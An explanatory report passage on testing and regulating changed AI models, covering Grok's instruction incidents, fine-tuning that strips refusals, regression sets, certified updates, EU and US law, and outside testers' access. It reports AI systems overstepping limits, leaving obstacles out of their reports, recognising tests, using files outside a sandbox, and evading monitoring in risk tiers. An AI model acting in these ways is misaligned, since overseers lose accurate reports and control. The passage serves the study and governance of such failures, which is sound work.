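An update can go wrong even if the model's weights don't change. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's system instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

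After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist views from users' posts. xAI traced this to a July 7 update that had accidentally added old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The instructions stayed active for about 16 hours. xAI identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the wording, and it stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault.

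The two incidents require different controls. Requiring a second person to approve each change could have prevented the May incident. In July, the harmful instructions reached the bot through a software update, so a reviewer who checked only the published instructions could have missed them. xAI needed to test the assembled bot, including its replies in hostile threads. Ordinary test questions might not have revealed the problem, because an instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm in a conversation about gardening.

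### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Customers can also cause these failures when they fine-tune a developer's model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary training data weakened the refusals too. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the model's rate of harmful responses to test requests from about 6% to 32%.

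Researchers call the wider problem catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages what a model learned before. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have devised defences against the loss of safety training, but that more sophisticated attackers have defeated them.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. This effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

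The furniture shop could run into the ordinary version of this problem if it fine-tunes its assistant on 2,000 polite conversations in which staff helped customers. The examples contain almost no refusals, so the assistant may learn to help with everything. A test of politeness and product knowledge would show an improvement. The shop would also have to retest how the assistant handles fraudulent refund requests and requests for other people's data, even though nobody meant to change that behavior.

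### A regression set, a fresh set and a release rule

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, says that test results for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent regression set of requests, to catch lost abilities, and a fresh set that reflects changes in how people use the system.

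A good regression set contains ordinary tasks, rare but serious cases, and every past incident. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that measures whether a model oversteps its limits when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

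A fixed test set gradually loses value because developers learn what is in it, its requests may end up in training data, and customers start asking for other things. Real work can supply fresh cases. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A company that reuses customers' requests in this way first has to remove personal data and make sure the test can't send real emails or payments.

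Tests can cause harm if a system uses the results to rewrite its own instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of such a system's benchmark tasks used security certificates that no trusted authority had issued. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks. Further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark didn't remove the problem, so a reviewer would have needed to read the changes to the instructions as well as the scores.

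A team should set its release rule before it sees the test results, because after weeks of work on an update it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. Abbas and colleagues divide failures by whether they can reasonably be weighed against an update's benefits. A late reply can be, since it takes up a known amount of staff time. For a severe harm, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, the company sets a maximum probability and doesn't release an update that exceeds it, however much better the update is at everything else.

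### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for comparing consecutive versions, t and t + 1. Let g(x) be the type of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or taking an action. The drift is the probability that the two versions choose differently:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Testers estimate drift on the regression set. If 30 of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, the estimated drift is 3%. For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 4%.

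Suppose the furniture shop tests three possible updates on 1,000 refund requests, and each changes 30 outcomes.

| Change in outcome | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid refund: sent to staff before, now paid | 26 | 15 | 28 |
| Valid refund: paid before, now sent to staff | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Invalid refund: paid before, now refused | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid refund: refused before, now paid | 0 | 0 | 2 |
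| **Drift** | **3%** | **3%** | **3%** |
| **Net change in correct outcomes** | **+30** | **0** | **+26** |

All 30 changes in update A are improvements. Update B has the same accuracy as the old version, so comparing average scores would show no difference, but 15 customers who used to get their money at once must now wait. Update C gets 26 more requests right overall but pays two refunds it should have refused. If the shop allows no invalid refunds in the test, update C fails despite its better score.

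The direction of the changes also helps to separate a real shift from chance. If an update were equally likely to make outcomes better or worse, 30 changes would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about 10% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 21 to 9 about 4% of the time. This calculation treats every change as equally important, so it can't help with deciding about the two bad refunds in update C, and someone has to read those cases.

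A model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers should first run the old version twice and compare the results. If the two runs differ on 20 of the 1,000 requests, much of the 3% drift may be random variation. Repeated runs of each changed request can show which differences persist.

A low average can hide a large change for a small group. If all 30 changed outcomes came from 50 requests in Polish, the drift would be 3% overall and 60% for those requests. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe failures should hold separately for each affected group.

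They acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the statistic can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. GPT-4o still answered people after the April 2025 update, so drift measured this way could have been close to zero while the advice got worse. The statistic would also miss a change from a right delivery date to a wrong one. Testers therefore need to score the answers too, and the score has to cover the quality that got worse.

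### GPT-6.2 and Mythos 5.2

Two releases from November 2026 show why customers must read such comparisons carefully. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, about two months after it introduced GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

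This kind of omission can make other errors harder to find. If the furniture shop's assistant can't open a customer's order history but reports that the refund is valid, an employee may approve it without checking. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. A company that runs the model in its own scaffold may not get the same protection, so it would need to write and test similar instructions.

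OpenAI also found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his blog analysis, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that this only partly fixed the problem. He is also unimpressed by the stable alignment scores, because he thinks that as capability grows, tests become more misleading and models face harder situations. In his view, a model that only matches its predecessor's score is therefore falling behind. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, but his argument is a good reason to add harder test cases with each version. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its scores may be a weaker guide to its behaviour in real use.

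GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released externally that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, although the version number suggests a modest update. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that the models abandoned too early and confusing replies, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, some of the complaints described a slightly different model from the one customers got.

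A new model's apparent improvement also depends on which older model it is compared with. Suppose a new model is tested in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and uses files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios. It would seem much improved if compared with its direct predecessor, which did so in 40% of scenarios, but barely improved if compared with another model the developer already sells, which did so in 3.2%.

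Customers can expect a large improvement in this respect if they move from the predecessor, but not if they move from the other model, because the gap between 3% and 3.2% would be two cases in a test with 1,000 scenarios.

Customers also need to know which safeguards were on during a test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the two models on November 9, explains that they share an underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that everyone can use it. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with an earlier Mythos would provide evidence about the shared model's tendencies, but it wouldn't show whether an update to Fable's safeguards blocks more legitimate requests, which customers would notice first.

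### What companies building on a model can do

Developers often let business customers request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept both available. Fixing the version this way, known as version pinning, gives a company time to test before it switches. ChatGPT users had no such choice in April 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone.

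Pinning holds only the model constant, so the company should record the model version, instructions, scaffold, tool versions and settings together. Without that record, the company can't tell which part caused a change or restore the combination that worked.

Before switching, the company reruns its own tests on the new version with the same instructions and tools. The developer's system card can't replace these tests, because the developer has never seen the shop's refund policy. Wording that suited the old model may not suit the new one, so the company may need to adjust its instructions and run the tests again. It can also have the new version process copies of live requests without acting on them, then compare its decisions with the current version's.

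Pinning a model version has drawbacks. Developers eventually retire old versions, so a company that never tests new ones may have to switch in a hurry. The company also misses improvements, such as better resistance to prompt injection, and new versions may be cheaper, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were. Pinning works best when the company sets a fixed date for testing the next version.

Undoing a failed update requires more than access to the old model. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but it could change the model's instructions within hours as a partial remedy. The furniture shop could similarly turn off refunds at once and then restore the old version. Switching back won't recover money the assistant has already paid out or erase bad notes the new version saved in memory, so the shop also needs a log of the assistant's actions and a copy of its memory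 from before the update.

Developers can make some updates without changing the model. Abbas and colleagues suggest storing new facts, such as a revised returns policy, in documents or memory that the model consults when needed. A company can then correct or delete a fact without retraining. Abbas and colleagues would change the weights only for patterns that have proved stable, and would use regression tests to check those changes. The stored material needs its own controls, because someone can poison it or it can go out of date.

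### Certified updates

Repeating a full set of tests after every update can be too slow or expensive, and the original data may no longer be available. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore try to prove in advance that an update will preserve a chosen property. Let θ be the model's current weights and M(θ, D′) the change that a training method proposes after using new data D′. Let φ score the result on a request x with correct answer y, with lower scores being better. The update method is safe to level δ if, for every possible D′,

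E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over requests of the kind the property concerns. In their experiments, φ is the error rate on an earlier task. With δ at 5%, the updated model must still get at least 95% of that task right on average, whatever data the new training used.

They enforce this by looking for a region around the current weights in which every setting meets the requirement. Suppose a model had only one weight, currently 0.50, and a proof covered every value from 0.40 to 0.65. If fine-tuning moved the weight to 0.60, the developer could accept the change. If fine-tuning moved it to 0.80, the method would bring it back to 0.65, the nearest certified value. Real models have too many weights for the method to find the largest such region exactly, so it searches for simpler shapes, such as a box that gives each weight its own permitted range.

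The guarantee is useful only if the region leaves room to learn the new task. A region containing only the current weights is safe but allows no update, and even a large region may leave no room in the direction the new task requires. The method can use a small sample of data from expected future tasks to look for a more useful region. After several updates, the weights must stay inside the regions for all the earlier tasks, which can leave less and less room for learning.

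The proof also relies on a finite sample of requests, so its guarantee about future requests holds only with a stated probability. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this type, an observed error rate of at most 1% on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the region would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. A stricter guarantee needs more examples or a smaller region.

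Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adapting a model to several languages. It matched or beat the usual methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no proof. These tasks have clear correct answers, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a chatbot gives honest advice. A proof offers little protection if the formula is wrong.

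Even a valid certificate covers only the chosen property, averaged over the chosen kind of request. It doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the new task, and an acceptable average can hide a rare severe failure unless the property directly covers that failure. The certificate also holds only if the requests still come from the same source. Adding a browser exposes the model to a different kind of text, and changing the system instructions alters every input without touching the weights. The method could have limited the damage from GPT-4o's new reward signal if OpenAI had written a usable measure of sycophancy beforehand, but it would not have stopped either change to Grok's instructions.

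## When the law requires a changed model to be assessed again

The companies in the previous sections mostly decided for themselves which changes needed new tests. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has limited that freedom for developers of the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. All four laws have rules for models that change after release, but how those rules apply depends largely on how developers interpret words such as "materially" and "substantially".

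### Lighter tests and full assessments under the EU Code

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk means large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing this risk, and it considers autonomy and tool use to be among the factors that can be decisive.

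Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show this by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which its chairs wrote with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to face less administrative work than developers who prove compliance in other ways.

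The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from August 2, 2026 the Commission can demand information, request access to a model or order a recall. Under the AI Act, developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

Every full assessment covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It must do this before it first releases a model, and again when certain changes occur, but it can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

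Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated. Each developer chooses when to run them and justifies the choice in its safety framework. The trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, wider user access, more computation per answer, or a change in the model's affordances, such as a new tool. The Code therefore allows the compute and calendar triggers of 2023 but doesn't require them. A developer could also omit new tools from its triggers if it could justify the ones it chose. A worrying result can lead to a broader test or a full assessment.

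### What reopens a model report

The developer records each full assessment in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions in effect become some of the triggers for another review. For example, a developer that argues a model is safe because customers can't fine-tune it will have to reopen the assessment before offering fine-tuning.

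More generally, signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions named in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more computation for each answer.
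- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings cast doubt on the old tests, or much better tests have become available.

The list covers most of the post-training enhancements that Davidson and colleagues described. It also means a model may need a new assessment even when the model itself hasn't changed. But the Code doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count as material.

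If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a large tool launch could need a month of preparation. If the reason for the update is external, such as an incident at another company, the developer only has to finish within a "reasonable amount of time". A developer acting in good faith can also send the AI Office the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The office may therefore see the detailed evidence three weeks after customers get the product.

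A developer must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. No update is required if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Anthropic's old six-month interval was meant to account for better prompts and scaffolds invented anywhere. Under the Code, a developer might treat a model as unchanged despite such inventions. Those inventions would then lead to a new assessment only if they undermined the explanation in the report.

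### Relief for models similar to ones already assessed

A developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" for each type of risk. The new model qualifies for relief if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and if the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer can disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but it must leave a safety margin for measurement error.

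A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators or a published summary of its report, and if it qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly update. These exemptions make sense for a cheaper, weaker version of an existing model. The weak point is the choice of reference model, because a model released before the Code came out can serve as one without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider it unsafe. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

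### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The Code applies to companies that provide models, and the AI Act has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. The guidelines describe this criterion as indicative, not strict.

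Few fine-tuning projects come near that figure, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a tiny one. The criterion spares small companies from a developer's duties, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Connecting a tool requires no training, so it can't meet the criterion.

The AI Act also requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The system must be assessed again after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company becomes a system's provider if it substantially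 modifies another provider's high-risk system or gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as hiring.

This test covers the whole system and its use, so adding a tool can count even if the model stays the same. But the definition doesn't specify how much a change must affect compliance. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

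### California, New York and Illinois

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds to an earlier model, so an update can bring a model under the law for the first time. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

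Every covered developer's report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A system card can serve as the report. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't specify which tests to run.

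California does not define "substantially modified." Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, while smaller ones don't have to state any criterion. A large developer therefore sets its own criterion and must then comply with it, which gives it a reason to keep the wording loose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the general approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A fixed list of modifications written in 2023 could well have omitted browser agents. But the law could have set a minimum, such as requiring a new report whenever a developer's own tests show a large gain in a dangerous ability.

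New York passed a broader law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, and California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same trigger as California's law for new and substantially modified models and doesn't define it either.

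New York has more ways to fill the gap. Large developers must describe their approach "in detail", and a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules to implement the law and consider more reporting requirements. The office could use these powers to clarify which modifications count. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state had opened registration for large developers and created an enforcement team by mid-November. A developer that fails to publish a required report or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

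Illinois followed with a law that takes effect on the same day as New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same duty to report on new or substantially modified models. Illinois also requires independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to do so. Outside auditors could make it harder for a developer to ignore its own criterion, though they can't easily enforce a vague one.

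### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's safety framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It defines three tiers for each of three risks.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help like that in public resources, or technical help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
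| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Does work equivalent to a human expert's and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

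OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. It also describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

Two of the highest tiers assume that someone has connected the model to tools. If testers do this well, adding a similar tool to the product later shouldn't change the tier, because the assessment already covers it. If they test the model with a weaker browser or laboratory system than customers eventually get, they may put it in too low a tier.

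Partly for this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It adds safety margins, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, as with ChatGPT agent's biological abilities. The framework doesn't state how large the margins are, so an outsider can't check whether the gains from a new scaffold still fall within them.

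OpenAI's rules for updating reports follow the Code but are narrower in places. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update include further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk. The Code's examples also include additional tools, more computation for each answer, and material changes in how others build the model into their systems. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether its most capable models need updated reports, and it won't consider an update necessary if the models' capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code allows that exception only if the model's propensities and affordances are also unchanged.

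A developer that followed OpenAI's published wording literally could skip a report that the Code requires, though OpenAI's examples aren't a complete list and the full framework that the AI Office receives may be stricter than the public summary. OpenAI also says only that it "may" run lighter tests from time to time, for example when it releases an updated model, while signatories of the Code commit to running them throughout a model's life.

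The framework gives no separate test for when a model has been "substantially modified", although California law requires a large developer's framework to describe one. The rules on updating reports could serve as that test, but OpenAI limits them to models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, comes closer to providing one.

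### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

In the US, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

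Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, a plan describes each change, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The manufacturer sets the passing scores in advance. Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans from one brand of scanner. Its plan could allow retraining for two more brands, as long as the new version detects at least 92% of strokes in a fresh set of scans and does no worse on the original brand. Only a version that passes can go straight to hospitals under the plan. Teaching the program to find tumours would need a new application because it would change the device's purpose.

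This works because the manufacturer can describe the change, the purpose stays the same, and the test closely resembles the device's real work. General models rarely meet all these conditions. A developer can predict that a model will get a browser, but not what customers will combine it with or use it for. Unlike brain scans, the attackers a browser agent faces also adapt to defeat it.

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension shows how quickly a passing score can become outdated. Suppose a regulator had approved a plan in 2025 that let Anthropic offer the extension to more users as long as fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded. Opus 4.5 would have passed in November 2025 but failed against the stronger attacks in Anthropic's 2026 test. A better plan would require skilled red teamers to write new attacks for each version. The regulator would then approve a procedure instead of a fixed test, and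 scores from different years might not be comparable.

Advance approval is more plausible for changes whose effects a developer has already measured. For example, a developer that has tested a model with up to 30 million tokens per task could get advance approval to raise the customer limit from 5 million to 10 million. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the original assessment. The Code requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the AI Office how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, but the office doesn't approve those plans.

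### An unchanged model gets a browser

Suppose a large developer adds a browser to its own chatbot without changing the model's weights, and the furniture shop separately connects a browser to the same model.

| Rules | The developer adds a browser | The shop adds a browser |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | New assessment before launch if the browser materially undermines the case for safety | No duty for the shop; the developer should have considered foreseeable uses of this kind |
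| EU rule on modified models | No effect, because the developer is already the provider | The shop doesn't become the provider, because it did no training |
| EU high-risk rules | Apply only if the chatbot has a high-risk purpose | Don't apply to ordinary customer service |
| California and New York | New transparency report if the browser makes the model "substantially modified" | No duty, because the shop hasn't trained a frontier model |
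| OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI is the developer | Updated report for an EU-covered model if the browser materially increases its risk | No specific duty to update a report |
| FDA change plan, if the product is a medical device | No new application if the approved plan covers the browser and it passes the tests | Doesn't apply |

Under the Code, whether the developer must assess the model again depends on its first assessment. The Code requires testers to match the tools they expect customers to use, so a careful developer may already have tested the model with a browser, in which case it can reuse the results. If the developer had argued that the model was safe partly because it couldn't act online, it would need a new assessment. Even if the browser didn't undermine the case for safety, it would change the model's affordances. For one of the developer's most capable models, that change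 would normally rule out the exception for unchanged models when the next six-monthly report came due.

California's law can be read either way on whether adding a browser modifies a model. It defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which could include a model with a browser. But it defines a frontier model by its training, and elsewhere distinguishes a model from the "other software" combined with it. On that reading, adding a browser doesn't modify the model. New York's law has the same wording. A developer could avoid the uncertainty by stating in its framework whether new tools count as modifications and publishing an updated system card when they do.

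The shop has no duty to reassess its assistant under any of these rules, even though the assistant's browser exposes customers to fraud and data theft. A hiring company might have to reassess its applicant-ranking system if it gave the system a browser to look people up online. If the original assessment hadn't covered this, the change could affect the system's accuracy and security enough to require a new conformity assessment under the high-risk rules. For the shop, a duty to reassess would most likely come from EU data protection law. A company that has had to assess a risky use of personal data must review that assessment when the risk changes, which could happen when an assistant that handles customer records starts reading the open web.

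## Outside testers: how long they get and which version they test

Developers run most release tests themselves, and a bad result can stop a launch. Outside testers such as METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes have less reason to want a model to pass. But these testers need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, so the developer decides when they start, what they can see and which version they get.

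### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents. The table gives miclchen's figures, except for the last row, which comes from METR.

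| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about seven months ahead; length of access not disclosed |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About two and a half months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
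| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
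| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The first two rows look generous partly because they measure something other than testers' access time. OpenAI started recruiting experts to test GPT-4 seven months before launch, but nobody has disclosed how long each expert had access to the model. The two figures for o3 may agree, since 15 working days is three weeks.

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. Among recent models, GPT-5 came closest to that length of testing. METR received it on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1, before the model's release on August 7. That gave METR 17 weekdays of testing, or 20 if it kept its access until the day before release. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6,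 or 15% of the Code's figure. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays.

These cases may not represent the whole industry, because many models had outside tests of undisclosed length and nearly all of miclchen's entries concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has one entry, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which testers had for "a number of weeks".

A list of durations also leaves out testers who get no access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar US organisations before release but not to the UK's safety testing institute. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

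### What testers can do in a week or two

Testers given one to three weeks mostly use the prompts and benchmarks they already have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is enough to find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate a model's abilities. Testers usually don't have time to design new tests, build a scaffold that suits the model or repeat failed runs. Tests that use a generic scaffold can miss much of what a model can do, so a hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model doesn't have.

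A developer can partly make up for a short testing period by sharing what it knows. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. But METR based its preliminary assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview.

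That was a sensible use of ten days, since METR could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in that time, but it means METR's conclusion depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's figures. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic had stronger rights over METR's later review of its August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that it removed nothing.

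Apollo Research decided that it couldn't reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6 without developing further experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. According to miclchen, Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26, ten days before the launch. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest.

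Apollo's decision is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, and readers learned more from it than they would have from a hurried verdict. But it also shows that a developer can release a model without the results of an outside test it arranged voluntarily. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment, although it had results from the UK institute and CAISI.

### Early checkpoints and released versions

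Testers often receive a checkpoint from before training is finished. The developer may then train the model further, add filters, rewrite its instructions and connect new tools. The test understates the danger if the tester's version is less capable than the final one, and it can overstate how easily the public could misuse the product if that version lacks the final safeguards.

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR believed the early Mythos snapshot it tested was already substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. The released model was probably at least as good at these tasks, since developers rarely train an ability away, but METR's test can't show how much it improved in those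 seven weeks.

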